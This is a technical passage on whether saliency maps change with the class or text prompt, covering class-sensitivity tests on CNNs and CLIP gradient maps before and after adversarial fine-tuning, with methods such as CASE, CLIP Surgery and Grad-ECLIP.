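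The large distances in the untrained VGG-16 also show that maps can change without tracking content. That network had learned nothing about any class, so its maps could not have moved from the evidence for one class to the evidence for another. They were far apart because each was a different sample of noise. Random pairs of classes are a poor test of content tracking anyway, because most of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are absent from any given photograph and the map then has no correct place to move to.

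A small distance can also be misleading when the two maps share a large part that doesn't depend on the class. If the maps for "dog" and "cat" are (10, 10, 1, 0) and (10, 10, 0, 1), the distance between them is 1.4, about a tenth of either map's length, even though the part that depends on the class has moved completely from the third pixel to the fourth.

In *Mutual Information Preserving Back-propagation*, Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021) repeated the test on VGG-19 with 1,000 images and found another way that distance can mislead. Deep Taylor decomposition, which divides a score among the pixels layer by layer, had a larger average distance between its maps than Guided Backpropagation or DeconvNet. But for individual images, its two maps were either almost identical or far apart only because one was entirely zero, which happened when a class had a negative logit. Deng and colleagues therefore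 judged the method insensitive to the class.

They also compared maps for "bull mastiff" and "tiger cat" on a photograph of a dog and a cat. SmoothGrad's map changed with the class, but its map for "tiger cat" also highlighted the dog. Because the photograph contains both animals, we can see which one each map should have highlighted, which we can't learn from an average distance.

### The most and least likely classes

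Rebuffi and colleagues used Spearman's correlation instead of distance to compare VGG-16's maps for the classes it gave the highest and lowest probabilities. They did this for 1,000 ImageNet images, one from each class. Spearman's correlation compares how two maps rank the pixels. It is 1 if the rankings are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed. Unlike distance, it doesn't change when a map is multiplied by a positive number.

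They hoped for a correlation near zero, reasoning that a map for a class that isn't in the image should be uninformative. Guided Backpropagation scored close to 1 at every layer they tested. So did Excitation Backpropagation, which passes credit back only through positive weights. A contrastive version of Excitation Backpropagation, which subtracts a map for an artificial "not this class" output from the original map, came closest to zero.

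Methods that add up signed values had negative correlations. These included gradient times activation, Grad-CAM, and a version of the gradient map that sums the channels instead of taking the largest absolute value. Rebuffi and colleagues attribute this to opposing relationships the network has learned between the two classes. In one of their examples, the most likely class is a Welsh corgi and the least likely is a black widow spider. A change that makes the image look more like a corgi probably also lowers the spider score, so the signed maps are roughly opposite.

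The result of the test can depend on whether the maps show signed derivatives or their absolute values. If the derivatives for the corgi are (3, 1, −2) and those for the spider are (−3, −1, 2), the signed maps have a correlation of −1. With absolute values the correlation is +1, and the maps look completely insensitive to the class. A strongly negative correlation is also no better than zero, because one map still largely determines the other. Even the target of zero is debatable, since the corgi's fur may be good evidence against a spider.

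Rebuffi and colleagues also propose meta-saliency to increase class sensitivity. It takes one small training step towards the class being explained and then draws the map from the adjusted network. This weakened the correlation for nearly every method. But each class then has a slightly different network, so some of the extra difference between the maps may come from the adjustment rather than the original network.

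In *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2020) also compared the maps for the most and least likely classes. They used Pearson's correlation, which compares values rather than ranks, and averaged the results over two networks (VGG-16 and ResNet-50) and two sets of photographs of everyday objects (PASCAL VOC and COCO). They also scored each method on the pointing game, which tests location.

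| Method | Correlation between classes | Pointing game |
|---|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.99 | 55.1% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.516 | 55.7% |
| Simple gradient map | 0.461 | 53.6% |
| Contrastive Excitation Backpropagation | 0.226 | 70.9% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.013 | 75.4% |
| Occlusion | −0.099 | 51.2% |
| RISE | −0.239 | 75.0% |

Occlusion covers one square of the image at a time and records how much the class score falls. It had a correlation near zero but the lowest pointing score. Guided Backpropagation's maps barely changed with the class, yet its pointing score was slightly higher than the simple gradient's. Class sensitivity and accurate location are therefore separate properties. Li and colleagues treat a low correlation as necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation.

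The simple gradient's 0.461 fits with both earlier findings. Suppose the object covers a quarter of the image, and derivatives there are typically five times as large as in the background. Suppose also that the derivatives for each class are independent random draws from a normal distribution. The signed maps would then have zero correlation and be as far apart as unrelated noise. But their absolute values would have a correlation of about 0.43, because both maps are brighter on the object. We can't tell from Li and colleagues' average whether real maps work this way, but the example shows that a moderate correlation doesn't require any agreement about the evidence for a class.

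### CASE and the runner-up class

Comparing the most and least likely classes is an easy test, since a corgi and a spider have little in common. In *CASE*, Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) compare the two most likely classes instead. They calculate what share of the top 5% of pixels appears in both heatmaps. A method passes if a one-sided Wilcoxon test shows that the median overlap is below 50% (p < 0.05).

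They tested Grad-CAM and four of its variants, which weight the feature maps in different ways, on four convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. For each network they sampled 1,000 images and kept those it classified correctly. These are the p-values:

| Method | ConvNeXt | DenseNet-201 | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.87 | < 0.0001 | 1 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.018 | < 0.0001 | 1 | < 0.0001 |
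| LayerCAM | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | 1 | 1 |
| Ablation-CAM | 1 | < 0.0001 | 1 | 1 |
| Score-CAM | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | 1 |
| CASE | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 |

Grad-CAM passed only on DenseNet. A p-value of 1 in this test means the overlaps tended to be above 50%, not just that the evidence was unclear. The 50% threshold is lenient, because two unrelated sets of pixels would overlap by only about 5%. With hundreds of images, a method could pass with a typical overlap only slightly below 50%.

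Even DenseNet's good results depended on the layer. Williamson and colleagues first used its last convolutional layer, where fewer than 20 feature maps were active for a typical class. When they switched to the normalisation layer just before the classifier, where nearly all were active, only Score-CAM and CASE still passed. Rebuffi and colleagues had found that Grad-CAM gave meaningful heatmaps only at the last convolutional layer of VGG-16. Grad-CAM gives each feature map a single weight, so if one responds to both dogs and cats, the heatmap can't separate them.

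These failures seem to contradict both Grad-CAM's near-zero correlation in Li and colleagues' study and *Introduction to Computer Vision*, which describes Grad-CAM's feature maps as better than pixel gradients at distinguishing classes. The choice of classes probably explains much of the difference. The two most likely classes are often similar, such as two breeds of terrier, and in a photograph of one dog the evidence for both breeds is on the dog, so faithful heatmaps for the two classes could overlap heavily. Williamson and colleagues agree that maps for unrelated classes should differ more than maps for related ones, but their main test applies the same 50% threshold to every pair. They also didn't test the simple gradient, so their results don't show whether it would do better.

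Their own method, CASE (Contrastive Activation for Class-Sensitive Explanations), removes what the class shares with its rivals. It finds the three classes that the network most often confuses with the target and averages the gradients of their scores at the last convolutional layer. Then it subtracts from the target's gradient γ the part that points along this average γ̄:

γ⊥ = γ − (γ · γ̄ / |γ̄|²) γ̄

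If γ = (3, 1) and γ̄ = (2, 0), the part of γ along γ̄ is (3, 0) and the remainder is (0, 1). CASE multiplies the remainder by the activations and turns the result into a heatmap as Grad-CAM does. The remainder differs from the gradient of a difference between logits, which would be (1, 1) here. Adding the same term to every logit can change the remainder but not that gradient.

This formula partly accounts for CASE's success in the overlap test. If there are only two classes, each is the other's rival. Say the cosine between their gradients is 0.9. When we remove from each gradient the part along the other, the cosine between the remainders is −0.9. Gradients that pointed in almost the same direction now point in almost opposite directions, so their heatmaps will tend to highlight different places whether or not the network uses different evidence for the two classes. Averaging over three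 rivals should weaken this effect, although Williamson and colleagues found that overlap hardly depended on whether they used one, three, five or ten.

CASE therefore needs a test that doesn't depend on its maps being different. Williamson and colleagues blanked out the top 5% of pixels and measured how far the network's confidence in its predicted class fell. On ResNet-50, the average drop was 0.141 for CASE and 0.136 for Grad-CAM, which is not a significant difference. On VGG-19, LayerCAM (0.154) and Score-CAM (0.147) did significantly better than CASE (0.132). So CASE's regions matter to the prediction about as much as Grad-CAM's do. But removing pixels that support both leading classes can also lower confidence, so this test doesn't show that CASE found what separates the two. A more direct test would measure how blanking out the pixels changes the gap between the two classes' scores.

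## Why did CLIP's simple gradient map hardly change with the prompt?

Gong and colleagues compared CLIP's simple gradient maps for different prompts on ImageNet photographs, before and after adversarial fine-tuning (AFT). AFT retrains the image encoder so that its output stays stable under small worst-case changes to its input. The original maps hardly varied with the prompt. After AFT, the maps showed the object named in the prompt and changed more from one prompt to another.

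Gong and colleagues support both findings only with example pictures. They don't measure how much a map changes between prompts, before or after AFT. This matters because speckled maps can look alike even when their derivatives are unrelated.

The closest they come to a measurement is a small user study of Grad-CAM. They showed 20 people photographs, each with four heatmaps for different classes, and asked which heatmap belonged to the correct class, without naming the classes. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. On photographs that CLIP had classified correctly, people got 73% right with the original model and 74% after AFT. On misclassified photographs, the figures were 40% and 65%. If the original model's heatmaps had been the same for every class, nobody could have done better than guessing, so they probably did depend on the text. But each percentage covers only five photographs,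 and people often picked the sparsest heatmap. The study also didn't include the simple gradient map.

Ganz and Elad (2023), in *CLIPAG*, had already looked at CLIP's gradients for a given text. In a version of CLIP with a vision transformer, the gradients had no visible relation to the text and showed a strong blocky pattern, which they attribute to the transformer's patches. Averaging the gradients over noisy copies of the image reduced the blockiness and helped somewhat, and adversarial fine-tuning helped more. They also relied on pictures, and they examined whether the gradient fits the text rather than how much it changes with the text.

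### How adversarial fine-tuning changes the gradient

AFT is a contest between an attacker, who looks for a small change δ to the image that alters CLIP's score, and a trainer, who adjusts the encoder's weights to make such changes harmless. Let I be the original encoder's embedding of an image x, T the embedding of its caption, and F the encoder being retrained. For each image, the attacker maximises this quantity and the trainer minimises the result:

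½ (T · E[F(x + z + δ)] − T · I)² − h(δ)

The bracket compares the new score with the original one. E averages over random noise z, and h(δ) is a penalty that keeps the attacker's change small. Fine-tuning starts from the original weights, which already reproduce the original scores. Gong and colleagues add the noise so that training doesn't get stuck there.

A small change δ alters the noise-averaged score by about δ · g, where g is that score's gradient, which is the SmoothGrad map. Suppose g = (3, −1, 0.5) and an attacker may change each pixel by up to 0.01. The change that raises the score most is (0.01, −0.01, 0.01), which raises it by 0.045. That increase is 0.01 times the sum of the absolute derivatives, so training the model to resist this attacker requires reducing that sum.

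More generally, each cost h corresponds to a penalty on the gradient, called the Fenchel conjugate of h. Gong and colleagues choose the penalty they want and work backwards to the cost. Their choice is the Huber penalty, which for a derivative u is

H(u) = u² / (2η) if |u| ≤ η; otherwise |u| − η/2

This is close to the absolute value of u, but rounded near zero. Penalising absolute values produces sparse maps. A squared penalty falls by 0.19 when a derivative shrinks from 1.0 to 0.9, but by only 0.01 when one shrinks from 0.1 to 0, so training mostly shrinks the large derivatives and leaves many faint ones. An absolute-value penalty falls by 0.1 in both cases, so training also pushes the faint derivatives toward zero.

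AFT is only approximately equivalent to this penalty. Gong and colleagues prove that the relative difference between the attacker's best change with and without the approximation is at most 5 / (2μσ²), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and μ measures how sharply h curves. In their main experiments, σ and η are 1/255 and the attack strength ε is 4/255, so μ = η/ε = 1/4. The bound is then about 650,000, which is too large to show that the approximation is good.

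The approximation also multiplies the gradient by the current mismatch between the new score and the original one. If that mismatch is near zero, the penalty almost disappears, and the main remaining term is ½(g · δ)², which the approximation drops. That term also grows with the gradient, so AFT should still push the derivatives down.

To train without captions, Gong and colleagues use the fact that T has length one. The change in a caption's score can't be larger than the change in the image embedding itself, so they limit the embedding's change instead:

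½ |E[F(x + z + δ)] − I|² − h(δ)

If the noise-averaged embedding stays within 0.05 of the original, no prompt's similarity can differ from its original value by more than 0.05. The training ran for two epochs on ImageNet photographs and left the text encoder unchanged. It used no text, so the maps' greater response to prompts is a side effect.

### The gains and the cost

Gong and colleagues tested how well heatmaps locate objects, using 12,419 ImageNet photographs with outlined objects. The model was CLIP with a ViT-B/16 encoder, and the prompt named the object's class. The table gives each method's pointing-game score and the share of the heatmap's total brightness that fell on the object. Grad-ECLIP is a heatmap method designed for CLIP.

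| Method | Pointing game, original | Pointing game, after AFT | Brightness on object, original | Brightness on object, after AFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple gradient map | 25.77% | 71.15% | 31.32% | 53.98% |
| Grad-CAM | 51.00% | 73.98% | 43.71% | 63.76% |
| Grad-ECLIP | 86.61% | 87.40% | 60.54% | 62.77% |

The simple gradient map improved greatly after AFT, but it still found the object less often than Grad-ECLIP did on the original CLIP, so the original network already had enough information to locate the object. The test uses only the correct prompt for each object, so these gains don't show that the maps depend on the prompt.

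Gong and colleagues report how accuracy changed for a larger encoder, ViT-L/14. At a strength of 4/255, its accuracy on ImageNet fell from 74.90% to 70.88%, and its average on 13 other datasets fell from 72.95% to 60.99%. The losses varied by dataset, and on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, accuracy dropped from 62.65% to 18.56%. At a strength of 1/255, ImageNet accuracy rose slightly to 75.92% and the average fell only to 70.11%, although EuroSAT still dropped to 31.61%. In the example pictures, even this weak version seems to make the maps much cleaner.

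The large gain and the loss of accuracy come from different networks, and the larger network may not show the same gain. In a separate comparison with the fine-tuning method from *Robust CLIP*, the simple gradient map after AFT scored only 33.19% on the pointing game, against 30.06% for the other method. Gong and colleagues don't name the encoder for that comparison, but it is probably ViT-L/14, which they use when comparing the two methods' accuracy. If so, the larger network lost accuracy, and the highest point of its simple gradient map still missed the object in about two out of three photographs.

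Training with captions gives better maps but a less accurate model. Gong and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-L/14 on the COCO photographs, once with the caption-based objective and once with the text-free one. The simple gradient map scored 49.10% with captions and 28.88% without, but ImageNet accuracy was 45.58% with captions and 56.76% without.

### Every prompt uses the same Jacobian

Different prompts can produce similar maps partly because of how CLIP computes its score. The score is the similarity s = f · T, where f is the unit-length image embedding and T is the unit-length text embedding. The simple gradient map for a prompt is JᵀT, where J is the Jacobian, the table of f's pixel derivatives, which is the same for every prompt.

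Because f always has length one, changing a pixel can turn it but never lengthen it. This means that Jᵀf = 0, so we can subtract any multiple of f from T without changing the map. Subtracting s f gives

∇s = Jᵀ(T − s f)

The vector T − s f is the part of the text embedding at right angles to the image embedding, and only this part affects the map. (If J instead describes the embedding before CLIP rescales it to length one, the same formula holds after dividing by the embedding's original length, and the subtraction becomes necessary.)

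ViT-B/16's embeddings have 512 components, so for a given photograph, every prompt's map is a mixture of the same 512 patterns, the rows of J. Any speckle in those patterns can appear in every map.

How similar the mixtures are depends partly on the texts. Take two prompts whose embeddings have a cosine of 0.80 with each other and similarities of 0.28 and 0.22 with the image. These are illustrative numbers, not measurements. The cosine between the two vectors that enter the formula is

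(0.80 − 0.28 × 0.22) / √((1 − 0.28²)(1 − 0.22²)) ≈ 0.79

Suppose J is such that turning the embedding equally far in any direction takes an equally large change to the image. The two signed maps would then also have a cosine of 0.79, and their correlation would be about the same if the derivatives averaged close to zero. So two prompts could name different objects and still have very similar maps, without any fault in the network.

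A real Jacobian probably amplifies some directions more than others, which can make the maps either more or less alike. We can split the two vectors into a shared part and a differing part. The cosine between the maps rises from 0.79 to 0.97 if J amplifies the shared part three times as much as the differing part, and falls to about −0.03 if it does the reverse. Sharing a Jacobian therefore makes the maps alike only if the texts also overlap or J amplifies a few directions much more than the rest.

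In the extreme case, J responds to only one direction. Every map is then the same pattern multiplied by a number, which might be 0.3 for one prompt and −0.1 for another. If we take absolute values and scale each map to full brightness, these two maps become identical, even though a small change to the image that raises one score would lower the other.

Some indirect evidence suggests that text embeddings have a lot in common. *A Paragraph is Worth a Thousand Captions* (Ghazanfari, Tabrizian et al., 2026) plots the embeddings of BLIP, a model that matches images and texts much as CLIP does. With short captions, the texts and images formed two separate groups. This would happen if all texts shared a large component that images lack, but the plot reduces 256 dimensions to two, so it can't show how large that component is. Prompts that follow a template, such as "A photo of a dog", also share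 most of their words.

### What the prompts share can't decide between them

Let C be the average of the two text embeddings and D half their difference, so that T₁ = C + D and T₂ = C − D. The scores are then

s₁ = f · C + f · D

s₂ = f · C − f · D

In the example, f · C is 0.25 and f · D is 0.03. Suppose we edit the photograph so that f · C rises to 0.30 and f · D stays the same. The scores rise from 0.28 and 0.22 to 0.33 and 0.27, and the first prompt still scores 0.06 higher. The common part cancels when we compare the scores, just as a function added to every logit does. The same argument works for any number of prompts if C is the average of all their embeddings.

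However, the common part appears in every map as the pattern JᵀC. If J treated all directions alike, this pattern would account for about 89% of the summed squared derivatives in the two example maps. A reader who wants to know why CLIP chose "dog" over "lawn" would mostly see derivatives that had no effect on the choice.

The common part sometimes matters. When someone uses one prompt to search a collection of photographs, f · C differs from photograph to photograph and can change their ranking. It also matters when an application accepts a match only if the similarity exceeds a fixed threshold.

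The original CLIP's gradients can't be the same for every prompt, even if the maps look alike. Gong and colleagues attacked ViT-L/14 by changing each pixel value by at most 2/255, and its ImageNet accuracy fell to zero. To change which prompt wins, an attack has to change the differences between the scores, so those differences must be very sensitive to the pixels. If the gradients were identical for every prompt, changing the pixels would raise or lower all the scores together. The maps may therefore differ in important ways that are hard to see.

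An experiment by Ganz and Elad suggests that some of these differences reflect the meaning of the text. They used CLIPDraw, a program that starts with random curves and repeatedly adjusts them to raise CLIP's similarity to a prompt. A separate CLIP model then had to pick the right prompt for each finished drawing out of 100. When the program used the original CLIP's gradients directly, the separate model was right for only 1% of the drawings, the rate expected from guessing. When the program used many randomly altered views of the drawing at each step, it was right for 70%, although a second judging model was right for only 31%. So the original CLIP's gradients contain information about the prompt that other networks can recognise, but only after views are combined. Because the program makes many steps and adjusts curves instead of pixels, the experiment doesn't show how much of that information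 a single gradient map contains.

### Transformers, false negatives and the shared Jacobian

Gong and colleagues suggest two causes for CLIP's poor maps, the vision transformer itself and false negatives in CLIP's contrastive training. This training pushes each image away from every other caption in its batch, including any that also fit the image. If a batch contains two photographs of dogs on grass, training pushes each away from the other's caption. Gong and colleagues argue that this makes the encoder less smooth.

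None of their experiments isolates the effect of false negatives. False negatives might make CLIP's maps worse, but they aren't necessary for speckle, since ordinary convolutional classifiers also have speckled maps. AFT also made the maps of a vision transformer much sparser and cleaner, even though that model was trained on ordinary ImageNet labels, with no captions and no contrastive loss.

The transformer explanation has better evidence. Gong and colleagues report that AFT improved maps more for transformers than for convolutional networks. *LibraGrad* (2024) identifies several operations in modern transformers that unbalance the flow of gradients, and corrects them by removing or rescaling parts of the backward pass. It reports that, without retraining CLIP, the corrected maps locate the parts of a complex scene named in the prompt. But the corrected backward pass no longer gives the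 exact derivative, and the paper combines it with a more elaborate attribution method, so the result doesn't show what the simple gradient would look like in a better-balanced network. Maps can also be poor without a transformer, since AFT improved those of a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 encoder.

Both of these explanations address why J contains so much speckle, but not why the speckle would stay the same when the prompt changes. An encoder could have a very noisy Jacobian and still give each prompt its own noise, as the untrained VGG-16 did for each class. A full explanation probably needs both a cause of the noise and the shared Jacobian, which explains how the same noise can reach every map.

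The shared Jacobian also suggests how AFT could make maps more sensitive to the prompt without using any text. The attacker looks for the change that moves the embedding furthest, so training should weaken the directions in which J responds most strongly. If those directions produce the part of the map that all prompts share, weakening them would make the differences between prompts more visible. This is a hypothesis, and Gong and colleagues don't report how strongly J responds in different directions before or after AFT. AFT may also just remove speckle that was hiding differences between the original maps.

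Adversarial training doesn't always produce well-localized maps. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) tested an adversarially trained CLIP model on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that classifiers often get wrong. In cluttered scenes, its activation maps were diffuse and poorly localized, like those of the original CLIP. Although these weren't simple gradient maps, they suggest that Gong and colleagues' clean examples may not be typical of difficult photographs.

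### Does the retrained model's map explain the original?

Gong and colleagues conclude from the maps that the original CLIP relies on patterns people can't recognise, whereas the fine-tuned model uses features that make more sense to us. If so, the fine-tuned model's map explains a different network, and we can't use it to learn why the original gave a particular answer.

AFT tries to keep the image embedding close to the original while making it less sensitive to small changes in the image. This deliberately changes the network's derivatives, which the simple gradient map shows. Two functions can have almost the same values but very different derivatives, such as a smooth curve and the same curve with a tiny, rapid ripple added. So even if AFT preserved every embedding almost perfectly, its maps could still misrepresent the original network's sensitivity.

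The attacks show that the original ViT-L/14 really does respond strongly to faint patterns. At 2/255, it got no ImageNet photographs right, while the version fine-tuned at 4/255 still got 53.68% right. Someone trying to understand the original's mistakes from the fine-tuned network's clean map would miss this sensitivity.

Fine-tuning also changes CLIP's outputs. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025), models decide which of two images is more similar to a third. CLIP with a ViT-B/32 encoder agreed with people 85.1% of the time, and 91.1% after fine-tuning with the *Robust CLIP* method, a close relative of AFT. This improvement means that the original and fine-tuned models disagree on some of the comparisons.

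Croce and colleagues also started from a plain grey image and adjusted it until its embedding resembled that of a chosen photograph. With the original CLIP the result was noise, while the fine-tuned model produced a recognisable version of the photograph. The original encoder can give noise and a photograph similar embeddings, so a readable map of the fine-tuned encoder does not show this property of the original.

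A map from one network can still help in studying another. Srinivas and Fleuret, for example, used such a map to choose which pixels to delete from an ordinary network's images. AFT maps might also help find the regions that the original CLIP needs. Checking this would require blanking out those regions and running the original CLIP on what is left. Gong and colleagues instead removed the highlighted pixels and trained new networks on the rest. Accuracy fell faster with AFT maps, which shows that the maps highlighted useful class information, but not that the original CLIP used it.

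The objection doesn't apply if people use the fine-tuned model itself. A hospital that replaces CLIP with the AFT version and accepts the loss of accuracy can use that version's gradient map to study its sensitivity. But it shouldn't use the map to explain the original model's decisions.

### Recent papers still show a single prompt

Researchers continue to publish gradient maps of image-text similarity without changing the prompt. Ghazanfari and colleagues show simple gradient maps for five models on four photographs, each with one long description. They report that the maps cover broad areas of the image and tend to highlight things in the description, such as lettering or the painted body of a truck. But they don't show a map for the same photograph with an unrelated description, so we can't tell whether the same areas would be highlighted for any text. They also blur the maps heavily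 before displaying them, which turns speckle into smooth patches and may make a map look more meaningful than it is.

Two of Ghazanfari and colleagues' five models share the same frozen image encoder and differ only in the text encoder. For a given photograph, these two models have the same Jacobian, so any difference between their maps must come from the text embedding. Comparing the two models is therefore close to swapping the prompt, but the researchers don't measure how similar the two maps are.

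*Expandable Modality Experts for Medical Vision–Language Learning* (Bappy, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows 66 examples of heatmaps from five models. In each example, all five models get the same image and the same prompt, such as "Chest X-ray showing pneumonia". The maps multiply gradients by features near the end of the image encoder, which avoids some of the speckle that appears at the pixels. Bappy and colleagues warn that the examples don't measure how well the models locate disease. The examples also don't test whether the pneumonia heatmap would change if the prompt named another condition.

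## Do other text-conditioned heatmaps follow the words?

Other heatmaps from the same CLIP model clearly change with the prompt, although its simple gradient map hardly did. The difference depends largely on where in the network researchers read the map.

A vision transformer represents each image patch as a list of numbers, called a token, and updates all the tokens in every layer. CLIP's version adds a class token, which collects information from the patches. After the last layer, CLIP turns the class token into the image embedding and discards the patch tokens, so their final values don't affect the similarity score, and training didn't optimize them to match a text.

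### Comparing each patch with the text

A simple way to make a heatmap is to compare the prompt with every final patch token, as if each patch were a small image. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Explainability of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training*, found that these maps usually highlight the wrong part of the photograph. They rescaled each map to run from 0 to 100, then subtracted the average brightness of the background from that of the named object. The average result was negative for all five versions of CLIP on all four datasets. For ViT-B/16 on PASCAL VOC it was −19.9, so a map for "dog" would typically be brighter on the background than on the dog.

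Li and colleagues trace this to the attention layers, where each token has a query, a key and a value. The layer mixes the values in proportions set by how well queries match keys. They found that the patches that best matched the text drew mostly on patches with unrelated content. Their fix, CLIP Surgery, compares values with values instead, so that each patch draws on patches that resemble it. It also skips the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. The altered layers run alongside the original ones, because changing several layers in place made the maps bad again.

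Here are the effects on PASCAL Context, a set of photographs with labels for both objects and surroundings, using ViT-B/16:

| Version | Object minus background | Overlap with the named region |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | −16.73 | 15.76% |
| Altered attention | 31.15 | 43.47% |
| Altered attention and shared features removed | 34.32 | 46.28% |

Changing the attention in only the last layer raised the first figure from −16.73 to 29.13, so the values entering that layer's attention step must already have contained much of the information needed to locate the named region.

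The last row of the table covers a different fault, bright spots in irrelevant places. Li and colleagues blame these on redundant features, which produce much the same pattern whatever the text is. Their best evidence is that the map for an empty string resembled the noise in the maps for real class names. Since an empty string names nothing, this pattern can't be evidence for any class.

To remove it, they subtract a weighted average of all the class names' embeddings, T̄, from the embedding T of the class they want to explain. If p is the token of a given patch, its brightness becomes

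p · (T − T̄)

This removes the same pattern from every class's map, so the differences between the maps are unchanged but easier to see. It also makes each map depend on which other classes are on the list. When there is only one prompt, Li and colleagues subtract the embedding of the empty string instead.

The PASCAL Context result is fairly good evidence that the repaired maps follow the words. Suppose a photograph contains only a dog and a lawn, and a method draws the same map for both prompts, with the dog 30 points brighter than the lawn. The method scores +30 for "dog" and −30 for "lawn", which average to zero. A method that produced the same map for every prompt would therefore be unlikely to reach 34.32 on photographs whose labels cover most of the scene.

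But a map can follow the words without explaining CLIP's score. CLIP calculates its score from the class token, using the original attention rather than the altered layers. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) similarly object in *Grad-ECLIP* that any map that compares patches with text may highlight features the model didn't use.

### Two maps of the same photograph

In *Attention Prompting on Image for Large Vision-Language Models*, Yu, Yu and Wang (2024) drew two maps from the same CLIP model, one based on the class token and the other on the patch tokens. They wanted to help a second model answer questions about a photograph by dimming the parts irrelevant to the question.

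Their first map splits up the class token. Each layer adds something to this token, so its final value is a sum of contributions from all the layers. An attention layer's contribution is itself a sum over patches, in which each patch supplies its value multiplied by the attention it receives. Yu and colleagues keep only the last few attention layers, which they take to supply nearly all of the score, and add up what each patch contributed. If ψₖ is the total from patch k, then approximately

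similarity score ≈ ψ₁ · T + ψ₂ · T + …

The map shows how well each ψₖ matches the text. The second map compares the text with the final patch tokens, as Li and colleagues did, but reverses the result because background patches tend to match best.

Yu and colleagues then asked about different things in one photograph. The first map moved to the blanket or the computer, depending on the question, while the second hardly changed. When the question was about the computer, the first map didn't highlight the chair and blanket in the lower left corner, but the second still did. The image, the network and the questions were the same for both maps, so the difference must come from which tokens each map uses. Yu and colleagues show this only in example pictures and don't measure how much either map changes.

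They suggest that the network uses blank patches to store information about the rest of the image, an idea they take from earlier work on transformers. This could explain why a patch of bare wall can match text about something elsewhere in the room.

Yu and colleagues combine the two maps because a question may depend on objects that it doesn't name. With the combined map laid over the image, the model LLaVA-1.5 scored 35.3 on the MM-Vet visual question test, up from 32.8. Earlier methods that mark the image in the same way for every question lowered its score. This suggests that following the question helps, but the methods also differ in how they mark the image, and a map can improve the answers without faithfully explaining what CLIP does.

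### Subtracting one heatmap from another

Yu and colleagues took the idea of splitting up the class token from *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, by Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt. Gandelsman and colleagues also made difference maps by subtracting the heatmaps for two descriptions of the same image, to isolate the difference between the descriptions.

Subtraction works well here because each patch's contribution is a dot product with the text embedding, so the difference between two contributions is

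ψₖ · T₁ − ψₖ · T₂ = ψₖ · (T₁ − T₂)

Suppose a photograph shows a dog in snow, and three regions contribute the following amounts to its similarity with two prompts. The numbers are made up.

| Region | "A dog" | "A wolf" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Body | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Snow | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Score | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.06 |

The body is the brightest region in both maps, although it does little to separate a dog from a wolf. In the difference map, the head accounts for most of the gap between the scores. The map's values add up to that gap, so it explains more directly why CLIP chose "dog".

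As with logits, one has to subtract the maps before stretching each to full brightness or setting negative values to zero. Yu and colleagues also divide each contribution by its length, so the differences between their maps no longer add up to the gap between the scores. Li and colleagues use the same principle when they subtract the average over a list of classes. With two equally weighted classes, their subtraction would leave one class with half of the difference map and the other with the negative of that half.

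### How Grad-ECLIP weights the patches

Grad-ECLIP, the method from Zhao and colleagues that located objects well even without adversarial fine-tuning, also starts from the class token. It uses only the last attention layer, and it gets the effect of the text from a gradient:

1. Calculate the gradient of the similarity score with respect to the attention layer's output for the class token. This gives a weight w for each component, or channel, of that output.
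2. For each patch, multiply the channels of its value v by these weights and add them up.
3. Multiply the total by a spatial weight λ, which depends on how well the patch's key matches the class token's query.
4. Set negative results to zero.

The brightness of patch k is therefore

Hₖ = max(0, λₖ · Σ_c w_c v_kc)

Suppose there are two channels, and a dog patch has the value (2, 0) while a lawn patch has the value (0, 2). Their spatial weights are 1 and 0.5. If the channel weights for "dog" are (1, −0.5), the dog patch gets 2 and the lawn patch gets −0.5, which is set to 0. If the channel weights for "lawn" are (−0.5, 1), the dog patch gets 0 and the lawn patch gets 1.

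In Grad-ECLIP, only the channel weights depend on the prompt, while the values and spatial weights stay the same, just as all simple gradient maps for a photograph share one Jacobian. Grad-ECLIP probably follows the text better because its gradient passes through only the last few steps of the network, where the values vary with the content of each patch. Zhao and colleagues also tried adding maps from several layers. On a test of matching photographs with captions, the faithfulness score (insertion minus deletion) fell from 0.033 with the last layer to −0.147 with all twelve.

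Grad-ECLIP doesn't follow CLIP's calculation exactly, however. CLIP passes the match scores between its queries and keys through a softmax, which gives nearly all the weight to a few patches. When Zhao and colleagues used those weights, the result looked like a plain attention map, so they rescale the scores to run from 0 to 1 instead. They also run the last attention layer with a single head, although CLIP was trained with several. Both changes make the maps cleaner, but as a result the maps don't show the exact proportions in which CLIP combined the patches.

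Zhao and colleagues compared maps for two texts on the same COCO photographs. For a person on skis, "holding" highlighted the area around the hands, and "standing" highlighted the legs and some sticks standing in the snow. Two of the other methods, raw attention and Rollout, give the same map for every prompt because CLIP's image encoder calculates attention without the text. Raw attention shows how much the class token draws from each patch in the last layer, and Rollout combines the attention from every layer.

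The table compares several methods on ImageNet photographs, with a prompt that names the correct class. The last two columns give CLIP's average accuracy as pixels are removed or added, starting with the brightest on the map.

| Method | Can depend on the text | Pointing game | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | No | 12.2% | 0.383 | 0.249 |
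| Rollout | No | 13.8% | 0.408 | 0.280 |
| Grad-CAM | Yes | 18.5% | 0.342 | 0.268 |
| M2IB | Yes | 26.4% | 0.363 | 0.335 |
| CLIP Surgery | Yes | 57.6% | 0.312 | 0.383 |
| Grad-ECLIP | Yes | 89.0% | 0.246 | 0.384 |

Gong and colleagues got 51% for Grad-CAM on the same set of photographs with the same type of encoder, so a method's score can depend heavily on how people apply it to a transformer.

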